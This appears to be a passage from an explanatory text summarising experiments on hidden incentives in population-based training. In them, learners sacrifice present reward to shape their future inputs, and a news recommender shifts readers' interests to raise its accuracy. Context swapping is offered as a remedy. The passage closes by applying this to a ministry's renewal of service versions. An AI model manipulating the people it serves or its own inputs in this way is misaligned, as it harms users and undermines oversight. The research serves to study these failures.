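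The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous choice. Defecting earns half a point more in the present round but loses a full point in the next one. Always defecting earns −0.5 per round, compared with 0 for always cooperating. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent counted only the present reward and should have defected. Its policy was a single number that determined how often it defected.

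With ordinary training, learners almost always passed both tests, predicting zero in one and defecting in the other. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, the learners often failed both tests, especially when replacements were frequent. The task and the reward had not changed, but selection kept learners that happened to give up some present performance to make their future easier.

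This is partly because selection depends on a learner's results over several steps, so an early sacrifice has time to bring later rewards. But agents also cooperated when selection followed every single step. Krueger and colleagues think this is because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and is already receiving the benefit. Langlois and Everitt found that a version of Q-learning had no incentive to avoid a supervisor's overrides, but it failed here for a similar reason. It cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even with no selection among learners and counting only the present reward.

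A remedy called context swapping moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that a different learner benefits from any sacrifice it makes. This reduced undesired behaviour almost to the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where a small neural network chose which kind of article to show at the top. Readers became more interested in the topics they saw, and those who disliked the selection visited less often. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training made the network more accurate. It also made the readers' interests change faster and further, and the mix of readers change faster. This extra change appeared only in learners with an accuracy above 60%, so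 the better learners were the ones exploiting their influence on readers. Context swapping didn't work well in this simulation.

These experiments measured whether learners changed their inputs, not whether they kept themselves in use. But ministries apply the same kind of selection when they renew the versions that have follow-up runs scheduled, even if those versions' world models contain only insects and fields. The ministry could try context swapping by giving each district's revision to a different version of the service, but this method assumes that the copies of the environment don't affect one another, and insects cross district borders.
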